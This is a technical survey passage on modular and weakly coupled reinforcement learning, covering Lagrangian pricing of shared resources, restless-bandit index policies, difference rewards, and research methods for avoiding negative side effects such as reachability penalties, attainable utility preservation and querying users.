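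The single network needed a long initial period of random actions to do well, while the modular agent did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that disagreement between modules replaces random exploration, since a move that serves one module takes the others to places they would not have chosen. The modular agent also reached stable levels sooner. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed the fourth level at 20, a value neither agent had encountered before. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the single network lost control of them and did not clearly recover.

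The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two agents had different rewards. A module's reward was the reduction in the squared distance of its level from the target. The single network's reward was the reduction in

$$D=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |5-h_i|^4}$$

where $h_i$ is the $i$-th level. This is not a sum over levels. If one level is off by 1 and the others are on target, correcting it earns 1 under either formula. But with the fourth level stuck at 20, and so off by 15, correcting the same error lowers $D$ only from $\sqrt{15^4+1}$ to $15^2$, which is a reward of about 0.002. The module for that level still earns 1. So the single network lost nearly all its incentive to look after the other three levels, and it might have coped much better with a plain sum of squared distances as its reward.

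Dulberg and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.5 for both agents because the single network performed best at that value. At the three-arm junction, 0.5 is the highest discount factor at which waiting is no better than moving. The experiments therefore don't test how well summed local Q-values would work for goals that require planning far ahead, where attractors are most likely.

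## Shared resources that link otherwise independent modules

The bunny's modules conflict over every move because they share one body. In other problems, each module controls its own actions, and the modules conflict only because they draw on the same limited resource, such as power, money or a repairer's time.

Some limits apply to each step separately. If a fuse lets only one of two motors run at a time, running one now doesn't affect which can run later. Such a limit violates premise 3 of the separation argument (freely combined actions) but leaves the dynamics independent. A battery or a fishery, by contrast, holds a stock that carries over from one step to the next. Its next level depends on what every module takes, so the stock links the dynamics as well.

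### One charge for two modules

Suppose a battery holds a single charge. Module A can spend it now for a reward of 6, or module B can spend it at the next step for a reward of 10. At $\gamma=0.9$, B's reward is worth 9 now, so the best plan is to save the charge. But if A's module doesn't track the charge, it sees only a choice between 6 and nothing. It spends the charge, and the total is 6 instead of 9. (If the battery refilled at every step, both modules could act and the total would be 15.)

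Because A's reward doesn't include B's 10, tracking the charge would not be enough to correct A's decision, but putting a price on the charge would correct it. At a price of 7, A loses 1 by spending the charge and B gains 2. Any price between 6 and 9 leads to the same decisions. The price affects only the modules' decisions and isn't subtracted from the total.

These are present values. B's module decides one step later, when the price would be $7/0.9=7.78$, which is still less than its reward of 10.

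### Pricing a limit on each step

A weakly coupled problem is a set of decision processes with independent dynamics and additive rewards, linked only by a limit on their joint actions. *Solving Very Large Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* describes heuristics for problems of this kind with thousands of tasks. Let $D_i(s_i,a_i)$ be the amount of the resource that module $i$ uses, and let $b$ be the amount available at each step. The joint action must satisfy

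$$\sum_i D_i(s_i,a_i)\le b$$

Lagrangian relaxation removes this limit and charges a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit instead. It also pays back $\lambda b$ at every step, so the reward becomes

$$\lambda b+\sum_i\big[R_i(s_i,a_i)-\lambda D_i(s_i,a_i)\big]$$

This reward is additive, the dynamics are still independent, and the modules can now combine their actions freely. The separation argument therefore applies to the priced problem, as Adelman and Mersereau (2008) show in *Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*:

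$$V^\lambda(s)=\frac{\lambda b}{1-\gamma}+\sum_i V_i^\lambda(s_i)$$

Each $V_i^\lambda$ is the solution of module $i$'s own Bellman equation, with $R_i-\lambda D_i$ as the reward.

For every multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, $V^\lambda$ is at least as high as the true optimal value. The penalty on a policy that respects the limit is never more than the $\lambda b$ added back, so the relaxation can't lower that policy's value. The relaxed problem also allows policies that break the limit, which can only raise the maximum. The tightest bound therefore comes from the $\lambda$ that minimizes $V^\lambda$ at the starting state. This $\lambda$ is easy to find because each policy's value is a straight line in $\lambda$, and the maximum of straight lines is convex.

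### When the relaxed value is wrong

Suppose a module earns 10 by using 2 units of power, and nothing otherwise, but only 1 unit is available per step. It can never act, so its true value is 0. In the priced problem, the value per step is

$$\lambda+\max(0,\;10-2\lambda)$$

This is 10 at a price of 0, 7 at a price of 3, and 8 at a price of 8. Its minimum is 5, at a price of 5. Over an unlimited future with $\gamma=0.9$, the relaxed value is 50 and the true value is still 0.

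The relaxed problem gets its 5 per step by using 2 units half the time, an average of 1. In effect, it replaces the limit on each step with a limit on the average, so units left unused in one step can be used in a later or earlier one.

Even when the relaxed value is correct, the price may not determine which module should act. With two such modules and 2 units per step, one module can act at every step, so the relaxed value of 10 per step is correct. But at a price of 5, each module does equally well whether or not it uses the power, so something else must ensure that exactly one of them acts at each step.

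With $N$ such modules and $N$ units, the error is zero if $N$ is even and 5 per step if $N$ is odd. This total doesn't grow with $N$, so the error per module shrinks towards zero.

### Restless bandits and index policies

Peter Whittle introduced the best-known weakly coupled problem, the restless bandit, in 1988. A controller can activate only a fixed number of projects, or "arms", at each step, and every arm's state can change whether or not it is active. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, as Narasimha and Gast (2025) note in *Model Predictive Control is almost Optimal for Heterogeneous Restless Multi-armed Bandits*. Whittle instead used the Lagrange multiplier on the activation limit to rank the arms.

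An arm's index in a given state is the highest price at which activating it is worthwhile. The index policy activates the arms with the highest indices, up to the limit. This policy makes sense only if an arm that is worth activating at one price is also worth activating at every lower price, a property called indexability. Each index depends only on the arm's own model, so adding an arm doesn't change the other arms' indices.

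For example, suppose machines A and B are both broken and share one repairer, who can fix one machine per step. A repaired machine works from the next step on. While working, A earns 1 per step and fails with probability 0.1, and B earns 2 and fails with probability 0.5. At the price where repairing a machine is exactly as good as leaving it broken, a broken machine is worth 0. A working A is then worth 5.26, as in the earlier examples. The repair takes one step, so A's index is this value discounted by one step, $0.9\times5.26=4.74$. A working B is worth 3.64, so B's index is 3.27. The index policy therefore repairs A first, although B earns twice as much per step.

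With only these two machines, repairing A first is the wrong order. Solving the joint problem gives a value of 19.67 for repairing B first whenever both are down, and 19.15 for repairing A first. The index compares repairing a machine with abandoning it, but here the other machine only waits one more step. If the repairer is otherwise always free, a broken A is worth 8.26 and a broken B 12.41, so waiting one step reduces A's value by 0.83 and B's by 1.24.

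A single price for all time also fails to capture this. The machines rarely need the repairer at the same time after the first step, so the best single price is 0, which gives a bound of 20.67. If the price is instead 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, only B is worth repairing immediately, and the bound falls to 19.85. The remaining error comes from later steps at which both machines are down.

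*Optimizing Treatment Allocation to Maximize the Health of a Population* (Adelman, Olivares-Nadal and Xie, 2026) uses a separate price for each period in this way. Patients compete for a limited number of treatment places and may occupy one for many periods, so capacity use carries over from one period to the next. The problem is still weakly coupled because each patient's state includes whether that patient is in treatment. At the longest horizon in simulations based on US Medicare data, the paper's policy gave over 1,500 more days at home per 1,000 patients per year than a policy that ignored the future.

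Two other recent papers extend index policies. Lopes Gerum, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Driver Allocation Under Latent Demand Regimes*, study grocery stores that share a pool of drivers and can't directly observe whether demand is in a busy or quiet phase. Indexability must be proved for each problem, and whether it holds in general with several actions and hidden states is an open question. They prove it for their stores by assuming that staffing doesn't affect the demand phase. Zamir and Hou (2026), in *Restless Bandits with Individual Penalty Constraints*, add a separate long-run limit for each arm, such as a limit on a device's energy use. Each arm then needs a second price, but the best second price depends only on the first, so one index per arm is still enough.

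### A tighter bound that is harder to compute

Adelman and Mersereau compare the Lagrangian bound with one from a linear program like Guestrin and colleagues' program for the ring of computers. This program approximates the value as a constant plus one function of each module's state, with conditions only for joint actions within the limit. It minimizes the average of this approximate value over the starting states. *Weakly Coupled Dynamic Program* (2014) shows that the Lagrangian value has the same additive form and satisfies all these conditions, so the program's bound is at least as tight. For the module that needs 2 units, the only action within the limit earns nothing, so the program gives the correct value of 0 instead of 50.

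The linear program's bound is tighter than the Lagrangian bound on average over starting states, but not necessarily in every state. In an example from the electronic companion to Adelman and Mersereau's paper, the linear program's average bound is 1 and the Lagrangian one is 1.24, but in one state the Lagrangian bound is tighter, at 0.6 compared with 1.

The linear program is also harder to solve, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of modules. In restless bandits, ranking the arms is enough to find the most violated constraint. But when the limit allows only one active arm and the optimal Lagrange multiplier on that limit is positive, Adelman and Mersereau prove that the two bounds are equal, so the extra computation doesn't tighten the bound.

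They also prove that the Lagrangian bound is exact if and only if some optimal policy for the original problem remains optimal when the price replaces the limit, and uses the whole budget whenever the price is positive. The module that needs 2 units fails this test because at a price of 5 its only feasible policy leaves the budget unused.

When the bound is not exact, the companion adapts a result by Dimitri Bertsekas to limit the error from choosing the joint action in a single state. With $K$ separate limits, the error is at most

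$$(K+1)\,E$$

where $E$ measures how far any one module's rewards are from being convex in its action, and is at most the difference between that module's best and worst reward. For the module that needs 2 units, this allows an error of up to 20 in one step, compared with an actual error of 5. The number of modules doesn't appear in the formula, but the number of limits does. If each of $N$ such modules had its own supply of 1 unit, the total error would be $5N$.

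How much the linear program improves on the Lagrangian bound also depends on the problem. According to Jingwei Zhang (2022), in *Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs with Shared Signals*, Adelman and Mersereau found an example in which the difference between the two bounds grows in proportion to the number of modules, although it was usually small in their experiments. Brown and Zhang (2023), in *On the Strength of Relaxations of Weakly Coupled Stochastic Dynamic Programs*, explain why it is usually small. If rewards are bounded and the limits meet some fairly general conditions, the difference stays below a constant however many modules there are. For many standard problems, including generalised restless bandits, it is zero. Both bounds can still exceed the true value, as they do for the two broken machines, where both are 20.67.

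### Losses with many modules

Whittle conjectured that his index policy becomes optimal when the number of arms and the number of activations grow in proportion. Weber and Weiss (1990), in *On an index policy for restless bandits*, proved that the best reward per arm approaches the relaxed value in this limit. To prove that the index policy also achieves this value in the limit, they needed a further condition, now called the global attractor property. It requires that if the share of arms in each state moved exactly as expected, the shares would settle at the optimal mix from every starting point. They also found counterexamples in which this condition fails and the index policy is not optimal even in the limit.

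How quickly the loss shrinks depends on how the limit interacts with chance. Suppose each of $N$ sensors has a new report with probability ½ at every step, sending it earns 1, and the channel carries $N/2$ messages per step. The relaxed value is 0.5 per sensor. But in some steps more than half the sensors have reports, and the channel can't use its spare capacity in other steps to send the excess. No policy can avoid this shortfall, which averages 2.0 reports per step with 100 sensors and 4.0 with 400. Per sensor, that is 0.02 and 0.01, so the per-sensor shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$.

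Now let the channel carry $0.6N$ messages, and let sensors without a new report send an old reading worth 0.5. The relaxed value is 0.55 per sensor. An extra new report replaces an old reading and adds 0.5, while a missing one subtracts 0.5, so the random variations cancel on average, except in steps when more than 60% of sensors have new reports. The average total shortfall is about 0.02 with 100 sensors and below 0.0001 with 400.

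This flexibility is the main idea behind non-degeneracy, a condition that many of the results require. In a restless bandit problem with a binding limit, non-degeneracy means that in at least one state, the relaxed policy activates some arms and leaves others idle. Arms in that state can absorb the random variations.

*Achieving an O(1/N) Optimality Gap in Average-Reward Weakly-Coupled MDPs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to problems with several limits. Ranking the arms is less useful there, because one arm may use a lot of power and another a lot of money. Instead, once the mix of states is close to the relaxed optimum, the policy solves a set of linear equations for how many arms in each state should take each action. It steers arms that don't yet fit this mix towards it, or leaves them idle until they can join. The policy has to round the numbers to whole arms, which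 accounts for the remaining loss of order $1/N$.

Other recent papers drop the assumption that all arms are identical. Zhang, Hong and Wang (2025), in *ID policy (with reassignment) is asymptotically optimal for heterogeneous weakly-coupled MDPs*, were the first to prove that the loss in long-run average reward vanishes when every arm may be different. Narasimha and Gast plan a few steps ahead with a linear program, carry out only the first step, then plan again. In their simulations, this method did better than Zhang and colleagues' policy, even when it planned only five steps ahead.

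For problems with a fixed number of steps, *Achieving $\tilde{\mathcal{O}}(1/N)$ Optimality Gap in Restless Bandits through Gaussian Approximation* (Yan, Wang and Ying, 2024) handles degenerate cases by planning for the size of the random variations as well as the average. *Weakly-Coupled Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (Fu, Moran and Niño-Mora, 2026) also does not require non-degeneracy.

| Result | Problem | Loss per arm | Main assumptions |
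|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | average reward, several limits, all arms may differ | order $1/\sqrt N$ | each arm forgets its starting state under its relaxed policy |
| Narasimha and Gast | average reward, restless bandits, all arms may differ | order $1/\sqrt N$ | arms left passive forget their starting states |
| Hong and colleagues | average reward, several limits, identical arms | order $1/N$ | one long-run distribution without cycles, non-degeneracy, and small deviations from the optimal mix die out |
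| Yan and colleagues | fixed number of steps, restless bandits, identical arms | order $1/N$, up to logarithms | a uniqueness condition, but no need for non-degeneracy |
| Fu and colleagues | fixed number of steps, several limits, groups of identical arms | the chance of exceeding any fixed loss falls exponentially | no need for non-degeneracy |

The last result measures something different from the sensor example, so the two don't conflict. In the first version of that example, the chance of a shortfall above 0.05 per sensor is 14% with 100 sensors, 2% with 400 and 0.003% with 1,600. The average shortfall per sensor only halves each time the number of sensors quadruples.

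For identical restless bandits, Hong and colleagues also cite policies whose average loss falls exponentially, given non-degeneracy and either the global attractor property or a weaker local condition. All these results assume that the modules' models are known. They also describe how the loss shrinks as arms are added, so they say little about two machines and one repairer. (Chen and Peng find that entanglement, too, decays under index policies as the number of modules grows.)

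### Modules that deplete a common stock

So far, a single controller has set the prices or chosen the actions. If separately controlled modules share a stock, they may exhaust it even when every module tracks the stock's level. Suppose two boats share a pond with 10 fish, and each can fish now or wait. A boat that fishes alone catches all 10, and if both fish, they split the catch. If both wait, the fish double and the boats split 20 at the next step. At $\gamma=0.9$, each boat's share of 10 is worth 9 now.

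| | B fishes now | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A fishes now** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 10, B gets 0 |
| **A waits** | A gets 0, B gets 10 | A gets 9, B gets 9 |

Fishing now is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both fish now. They get 10 in total, although they could have had 18. This is called the "tragedy of the commons", after a 1968 article by Garrett Hardin.

A price on fish caught now would work here as it did for the battery. Each fish left in the pond becomes two at the next step, together worth 1.8 now. At a price of 1.8 per fish, catching a fish worth 1 is a net loss. But whoever sets the price has to know how fast the fish reproduce.

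### Rewarding a module for its effect on the total

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Reward Functions in Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, change the modules' rewards instead. Let $G(z)$ be the total reward for a complete history $z$ of the system. Module $i$ receives

$$G(z)-G(z^{(i)})$$

where $z^{(i)}$ is the same history with everything that module $i$'s choice affects replaced by fixed values. Wolpert and Tumer call this the "Wonderful Life Utility". The second term doesn't depend on what module $i$ chooses, so a change in its behaviour raises its own reward exactly when it raises the total.

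When modules share a stock, the replacement has to cover more than the module's own catch. Suppose boat B waits, and A's reward is the total catch minus the total with A's catch removed from the record. If A fishes now, the total is 10 and B catches nothing, so A gets $10-0=10$. If A waits, the total is 18 and B catches 9, so A gets $18-9=9$. Each reward equals A's own catch, so A still has its original incentive to fish now. The replacement must also cover the later stock and B's later catch, because A's choice affects both. The subtracted amount is then the same whether A fishes now or waits, so waiting earns A 8 more, equal to the increase in the total.

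This removes the reason to fish first, but it doesn't guarantee the best result. If B fishes now, the total is 10 whatever A does, so A gains nothing by waiting. The same is true of B if A fishes now, so both boats fishing now is still stable. Wolpert and Tumer claim only that when every module has optimised its reward given what the others do, the total is at a critical point, such as a local maximum.

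Rewarding every module with the total would also align their incentives, but in a large system that reward is hard to learn from because the effects of all the other modules' actions obscure the effect of a module's own. Subtracting the second term removes much of this noise.

Wolpert and Tumer tested this on a version of Brian Arthur's bar problem, with 60 agents who each choose which nights of the week to go to a bar. If $x$ agents come on a given night, that night adds $x\,e^{-x/c}$ to the total, where $c$ is the ideal attendance. When each agent goes out once a week, $c=3$, and the best arrangement is to send three agents on each of six nights and the other 42 on the seventh. The total is then 6.6, compared with about 3.4 if the agents spread out evenly.

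If agents received equal shares of their night's reward, they would move away from that arrangement. An agent that moved from the crowded night to one of the others would be the fourth there and would receive 0.26 instead of almost nothing. But the move would lower the contribution of the night it joined from 1.10 to 1.05, so an agent rewarded for its effect on the total would stay on the crowded night.

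In experiments averaged over 20 runs, agents that received the whole total did poorly, and much worse as they had to choose more nights. Replacing an agent's action with a fixed average action worked well for any number of nights, but replacing it with attendance every night worked badly when agents went out only once or twice a week.

The bar problem tests congestion rather than depletion, because a crowded night doesn't reduce what is available the following week. To choose the best replacement values, Wolpert and Tumer assume that an agent's action has almost no effect on what the others do later. This approximation is reasonable for the bar but poor for a fishery, where a large catch now changes every boat's later choices. The method also takes the total as given, so it can't correct for damage that the total leaves out.

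## Side effects on state variables that no module's reward covers

Some harm doesn't lower the total reward. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car that splashes pedestrians because it doesn't slow down for puddles. If the car's reward depends only on travel time, not slowing down maximizes its reward.

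To describe such harm in a decomposed problem, write the state as $(s_1,\dots,s_n,z)$, where $s_i$ is module $i$'s part and $z$ lies outside the scope of every module's reward. If the modules can change $z$, it is an unowned variable. In the simplest case,

$$P(s',z'\mid s,z,a)=P_z(z'\mid s,z,a)\prod_i P_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$$

so the modules affect $z$, but $z$ doesn't affect them.

### Three uses of a stream

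Suppose machines A and B stand beside a stream and can leak oil into it. Villagers might swim in the stream, although no module's reward covers swimming. The machines might take their cooling water from the stream, so that pollution makes them fail sooner even though nobody values the stream for itself. Or a third module might run a trout farm downstream, with a reward that depends on clean water. In that case the stream is owned, because that module's reward covers it.

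To tell these situations apart, imagine a single learner that observes everything and receives the total of the modules' rewards:

| Use of the stream | Does a module's reward depend on it? | Would the single learner keep it clean? |
|---|---|---|
| swimming | no | no |
| cooling water | only through later failures | yes, if the machines would lose more than they gain |
| trout farm | yes | yes, if the farm would lose more than the machines gain |

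The swimming and cooling water examples both violate premise 4 (coverage) of the separation argument, because no module's state includes the stream. The trout farm example satisfies premise 4 but violates premise 2 (independent dynamics), like the example of the machine whose fan cooled its neighbour.

### Damage outside every reward

In the village example, suppose machine A earns 1 per step with an oil filter and 1.01 without it, because the filter uses a little power. The machine fails with probability 0.1 per step either way. Running it without the filter permanently pollutes the stream, and the villagers would pay 1,000 to prevent that.

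The Bellman equation that A's module solves involves only machine A, so $z$ does not appear in it. Letting the module observe the stream would change nothing, because neither the reward nor the machine's next state depends on it. Two actions with the same reward and the same effect on the machine therefore have the same Q-value, whatever they do to the stream. At $\gamma=0.9$, the machine's value is 5.26 with the filter and 5.32 without it, so the module removes the filter for a gain of 0.05, however large the damage.

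Adding modules doesn't help, because each new machine's reward is also independent of the stream, and each has an opportunity to gain by polluting it. The mistake won't show up in the modules' data either, because the rewards are additive, the modules' own dynamics are independent, and every module receives the reward it predicted. Their values add up exactly to the optimal value of a total reward that doesn't include the village.

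### Damage that returns to the modules

If the stream supplies cooling water instead, the pollution lowers the modules' own returns. Suppose that a polluted stream raises each machine's failure rate from 0.1 to 0.5 from the next step on, and that A now earns 1.2 without its filter. A's module leaves the stream out of its model, so it predicts a value of $1.2/0.19=6.32$. But A has clean water for only one step. After that, a working machine is worth $1.2/0.55=2.18$, so the true value is $1.2+0.81\times2.18=2.97$, compared with 5.26 with the filter.

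A's module will eventually learn the higher failure rate from its own data, but by then the stream will already be polluted. If its model had included the stream, the module would have kept the filter.

As with the fan, however, a better model wouldn't include B's losses in A's module. If A earned 2.2 without the filter, polluting would be worth 5.44 to A, a gain of 0.18. The value for machine B, which always earns 1 per step while up, would fall from 5.26 to 2.47.

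### A module that owns the variable

The obvious remedy for the village is to add a module whose reward falls by 1,000 if the stream becomes polluted. To do this, the designer must know that the stream matters, how to measure its state, and what it is worth. Designers often learn what matters too late. For example, Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that the danger of robot vacuum cleaners catching the hair of people lying on the floor emerged only when the robots reached homes in Asia.

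The new module's reward covers the stream, but like the trout farm, the module can't operate the filter, so another module can still damage the stream. If one arbitrator chooses all the actions, it can add the new module's Q-values to the others. If A's module alone controls the filter, its reward needs a penalty for polluting, much like the price on a shared resource.

Such charges work well when each module contributes separately to the harm. But suppose two cranes can each hang a load of 0.6 on a beam that breaks above 1, and a broken beam counts as a harm of 10. One load does no harm, and two loads do a harm of 10. The mixed difference of the harm is $10-0-0+0=10$, so no sum of separate charges can reproduce the harm.

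An equal split charges each crane 5 for hanging its load. How well this works depends on what each load earns:

| Earned per load | Best plan | Best total | Plan with a charge of 5 each | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | one crane | 4 | neither | 0 |
| 6 | one crane | 6 | both | 2 |
| 12 | both | 14 | both | 14 |

Whenever a load earns less than 10, only one crane should work. Charging both cranes the same amount can't reliably achieve this, because identical modules would then have the same preferences. Charging one crane nothing and the other 10 would give the right result in all three rows, but then the second crane would also stand idle on days when the first had nothing to lift.

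### Dividing the blame

Rustagi and Saisubramanian study this combination of independent tasks and joint harm. Their method has four steps:

1. Each robot plans its own task and ignores side effects.
2. A central monitor calculates the joint penalty that these plans would cause.
3. If the penalty is too high, an algorithm called RECON divides it among the robots.
4. The robots plan again, giving priority to their tasks and using their share of the penalty to choose among plans that do the task well enough.

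Let $R_N(s)$ be the joint penalty in state $s$ and $R_N^*$ the largest possible penalty. Let $m_i(s)$ be the lowest penalty that robot $i$ could have achieved by changing only the relevant features under its control, such as the size of the shelf it carries, while everything else stayed the same. RECON charges robot $i$

$$B_i(s)=\frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s)=\tfrac12\big[R_N^*+\varepsilon+R_N(s)-m_i(s)\big]$$

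where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

When two cranes are loaded, either could have saved the beam, so each has $b_i=10$ and receives a penalty of 5. Adding a third, idle crane changes the penalties to 4, 4 and 2, although the idle crane played no part in the break. If all three cranes are loaded, none could have saved the beam alone. A rule that penalized each crane only for the difference it made would then penalize none of them, whereas RECON gives each a penalty of 3.33. Both results come from the constant $R_N^*$ in the formula, which ensures that the penalties always add up to the full amount but also penalizes cranes that weren't involved.

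The right penalty for each robot depends on what all the robots are doing, but each robot plans with a penalty that depends only on its own state. Once the robots change their plans, the old penalties may be wrong. Rustagi and Saisubramanian therefore train a predictor on the assigned penalties and, in one version, also on penalties for hypothetical situations.

They tested RECON in three simulated settings: underwater robots that carry chemical samples past coral, kitchen robots that should keep food away from garbage bins, and warehouse robots that carry large shelves through narrow corridors. When half the robots revised their plans, RECON produced lower penalties in all three settings than either a difference reward, which scores a robot by its effect on the penalty, or a "considerate" reward, which combines a robot's task reward with the other robots' penalties. A separate test used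 two real robots on a map where they couldn't avoid every side effect.

| Method | Side-effect states, two real robots | Minutes for 100 simulated robots (underwater, kitchen, warehouse) |
|---|---|---|
| tasks only | 40% | not reported |
| difference reward | 39% | 2.9, 174, 10.0 |
| considerate reward | 47% | 1.1, 121, 9.1 |
| RECON with a predictor and hypothetical cases | 10% | 5.7, 288, 19.0 |

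In the simulations, the penalty for $N$ robots with the same harmful feature is proportional to $\log(\alpha N+1)$. At $\alpha=1$, one robot causes a penalty of 0.69 and two cause 1.10, so the second adds less than the first and the mixed difference is −0.29. One robot does most of the harm that two do, even though the paper assumes that robots acting alone do little or none. The experiments therefore don't test threshold harm like the broken beam, where the first robot does no harm.

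RECON also needs the penalty function from the start, either from the designers or from human feedback. It only divides up the penalty for known harms, so it can't discover unknown ones.

### Asking people

An agent can find out whether a change matters by asking the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a robot that has to turn off a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. The robot changes only features that the user has explicitly permitted it to change, and it may ask one question about the others.

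The robot picks its question by minimax regret, which means it asks the question that makes its largest possible regret as small as possible. Regret is the difference in value between the best plan the user would allow and the plan the robot ends up with. Suppose a plan with no side effects is worth 5, one that dirties the carpet is worth 9, and one that opens a door is worth 7. The robot should ask about the carpet, because if the answer is no, it settles for the plan worth 5 and may miss a permitted plan worth 7, a regret of 2. If it asks about the door and the answer is no, it may miss a permitted plan worth 9, a regret of 4.

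*On Querying for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes*, a short version of the same work, reports that the method was much faster than a more exhaustive search and chose better questions than the best known heuristic. The method assumes that the robot already knows one safe plan. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, drops this assumption. Its method aims to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

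Neither version requires knowing in advance which features people value. But the robot's state description must include those features, since a robot without a variable for the carpet can't ask about it.

People can also say how bad a side effect is. In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let a robot learn a penalty from several kinds of feedback, including approval, corrections, demonstrations and gaze. The robot groups similar states and asks more questions in groups where recent answers contradicted its predictions. It chooses the kind of feedback by weighing how informative it has been, how much effort it takes, and how likely the person is to respond. The method assumes accurate answers and immediate side effects, so it wouldn't cover oil that reaches the village a week later.

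### Preserving options

Other methods try to avoid damage without knowing what people value. They penalise an agent for reducing what it could still do afterwards, because damage often removes options. (Nobody can put flowers in a broken vase.) Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a multiple of

$$d(s_t;s_t')=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s_t';s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

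from the task reward. Here $s_t$ is the current state, $s_t'$ is a baseline state for comparison, and $R(x;y)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1 if it is already there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states.

The choice of baseline strongly affects how the agent behaves. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. An agent that compared the present with the starting state took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. An agent that compared the present with a world where it had never acted collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. Comparing the present with what would have happened if the agent had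 skipped only its last action avoided both problems.

These results come from tiny grids, and Krakovna and colleagues tuned the penalty's weight in each one using the designer's true preferences, which nobody could do for an unknown side effect. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. On a winding road, a car that does nothing crashes, so spilling coffee in the car is not penalized relative to that baseline.

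*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows that the stepwise baseline also has trouble with delayed effects. In its example, an agent opens the door to leave a house, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent receives the penalty for the expected damage when it opens the door. After that, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. The paper therefore recommends a baseline that runs from the start of the task. But with that baseline, the agent in the conveyor belt example undid something useful. The penalty alone doesn't distinguish this from closing the door, which undoes something harmful.

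The 2020 method rewards the agent for its ability to complete possible future tasks. If everything is deterministic, the extra reward is proportional to

$$\sum_i F(i)\,\min\big(V_i^*(s_t),\,V_i^*(s_t')\big)$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$ and $V_i^*$ is its optimal value. Taking the minimum removes the incentive to interfere. No term can exceed $V_i^*(s_t')$, and an agent that follows the baseline reaches this maximum for every task. Without the baseline, the agent would benefit from keeping the sushi available for later.

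| Average side effects per run | Vase in the path | Box near a corner | Two boxes, two coins | Three boxes, three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| task reward only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| future tasks, neural network | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the last three grids, the task requires an irreversible change, such as moving the box or collecting a coin. Once the agent can no longer return to the start, trying to preserve reversibility gives it no reason to avoid further damage, but the future-task reward still does.

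### Preserving the ability to pursue arbitrary goals

Attainable utility preservation replaces future tasks with arbitrary reward functions. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals often also stays able to pursue the correct one, which nobody has managed to specify. For a set $\mathcal R$ of auxiliary rewards with optimal Q-functions $Q_i^*$, and with $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the agent maximises

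$$R(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal R|}\sum_{i}\big|Q_i^*(s,a)-Q_i^*(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tests this in SafeLife, a game with billions of states based on Conway's Game of Life. The agent earns reward by building or removing patterns of cells, and the side effects are changes to green cells, which its reward doesn't cover. The paper uses a single auxiliary reward, the output of a network trained to compress screens from random play into one number.

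| Task | Side effects, compared with the same learner without a penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| build patterns | 28% | higher |
| build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| remove red cells | about 75% | similar |
| build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

Surprisingly, a single uninformative reward works. Turner and colleagues suspect this is because destroying patterns makes many different goals harder at once. A simple penalty for any change from the starting state prevented side effects better than their method when more green cells were present and when the task was to remove red cells, but it earned a lower reward. When new cells appeared at random, an agent with this simple penalty usually earned nothing. The weight $\lambda$ needs to be chosen carefully, because at high values the agent stopped moving entirely.

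A recent variant, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), averages only the negative changes, so it does not penalize the agent for improving its options. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q-functions with arbitrary scores and adjust $\lambda$ during use to keep the long-run rate of observed bad outcomes below a chosen target.

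### Concern for others' returns

An agent's own options can be a poor guide to the harm it does to others. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, instead add other agents' expected returns to the agent's reward when it finishes its task. With $r_1$ for the agent's own reward and $s'$ for the state it leaves behind, the last reward is

$$\alpha_1 r_1+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,V(s')$$

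where $P(V)$ is the probability that $V$ is the value function of whoever comes next. The weight $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient".

In one experiment, an agent cooks with peanuts in a shared kitchen, and the next cook is allergic to them. An agent that considered only its own future tasks spent one extra step cleaning, which was not enough for the allergic cook. An agent that considered the next cook's returns spent two steps disinfecting the kitchen, and the next cook lost nothing.

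Too much concern for other agents can make things worse. In another experiment, walking through an agent's garden reduces its owner's reward by 20. With $\alpha_2=1$, the first agent walked around the garden. With $\alpha_2=10$, it also gave up 50 in reward to build a fence that forced a third agent to take a longer route. The fence saved the owner 20, but the first and third agents together lost more than 50. In a third experiment, the average reward of two agents fell when the first became so helpful that it carried the second's materials.

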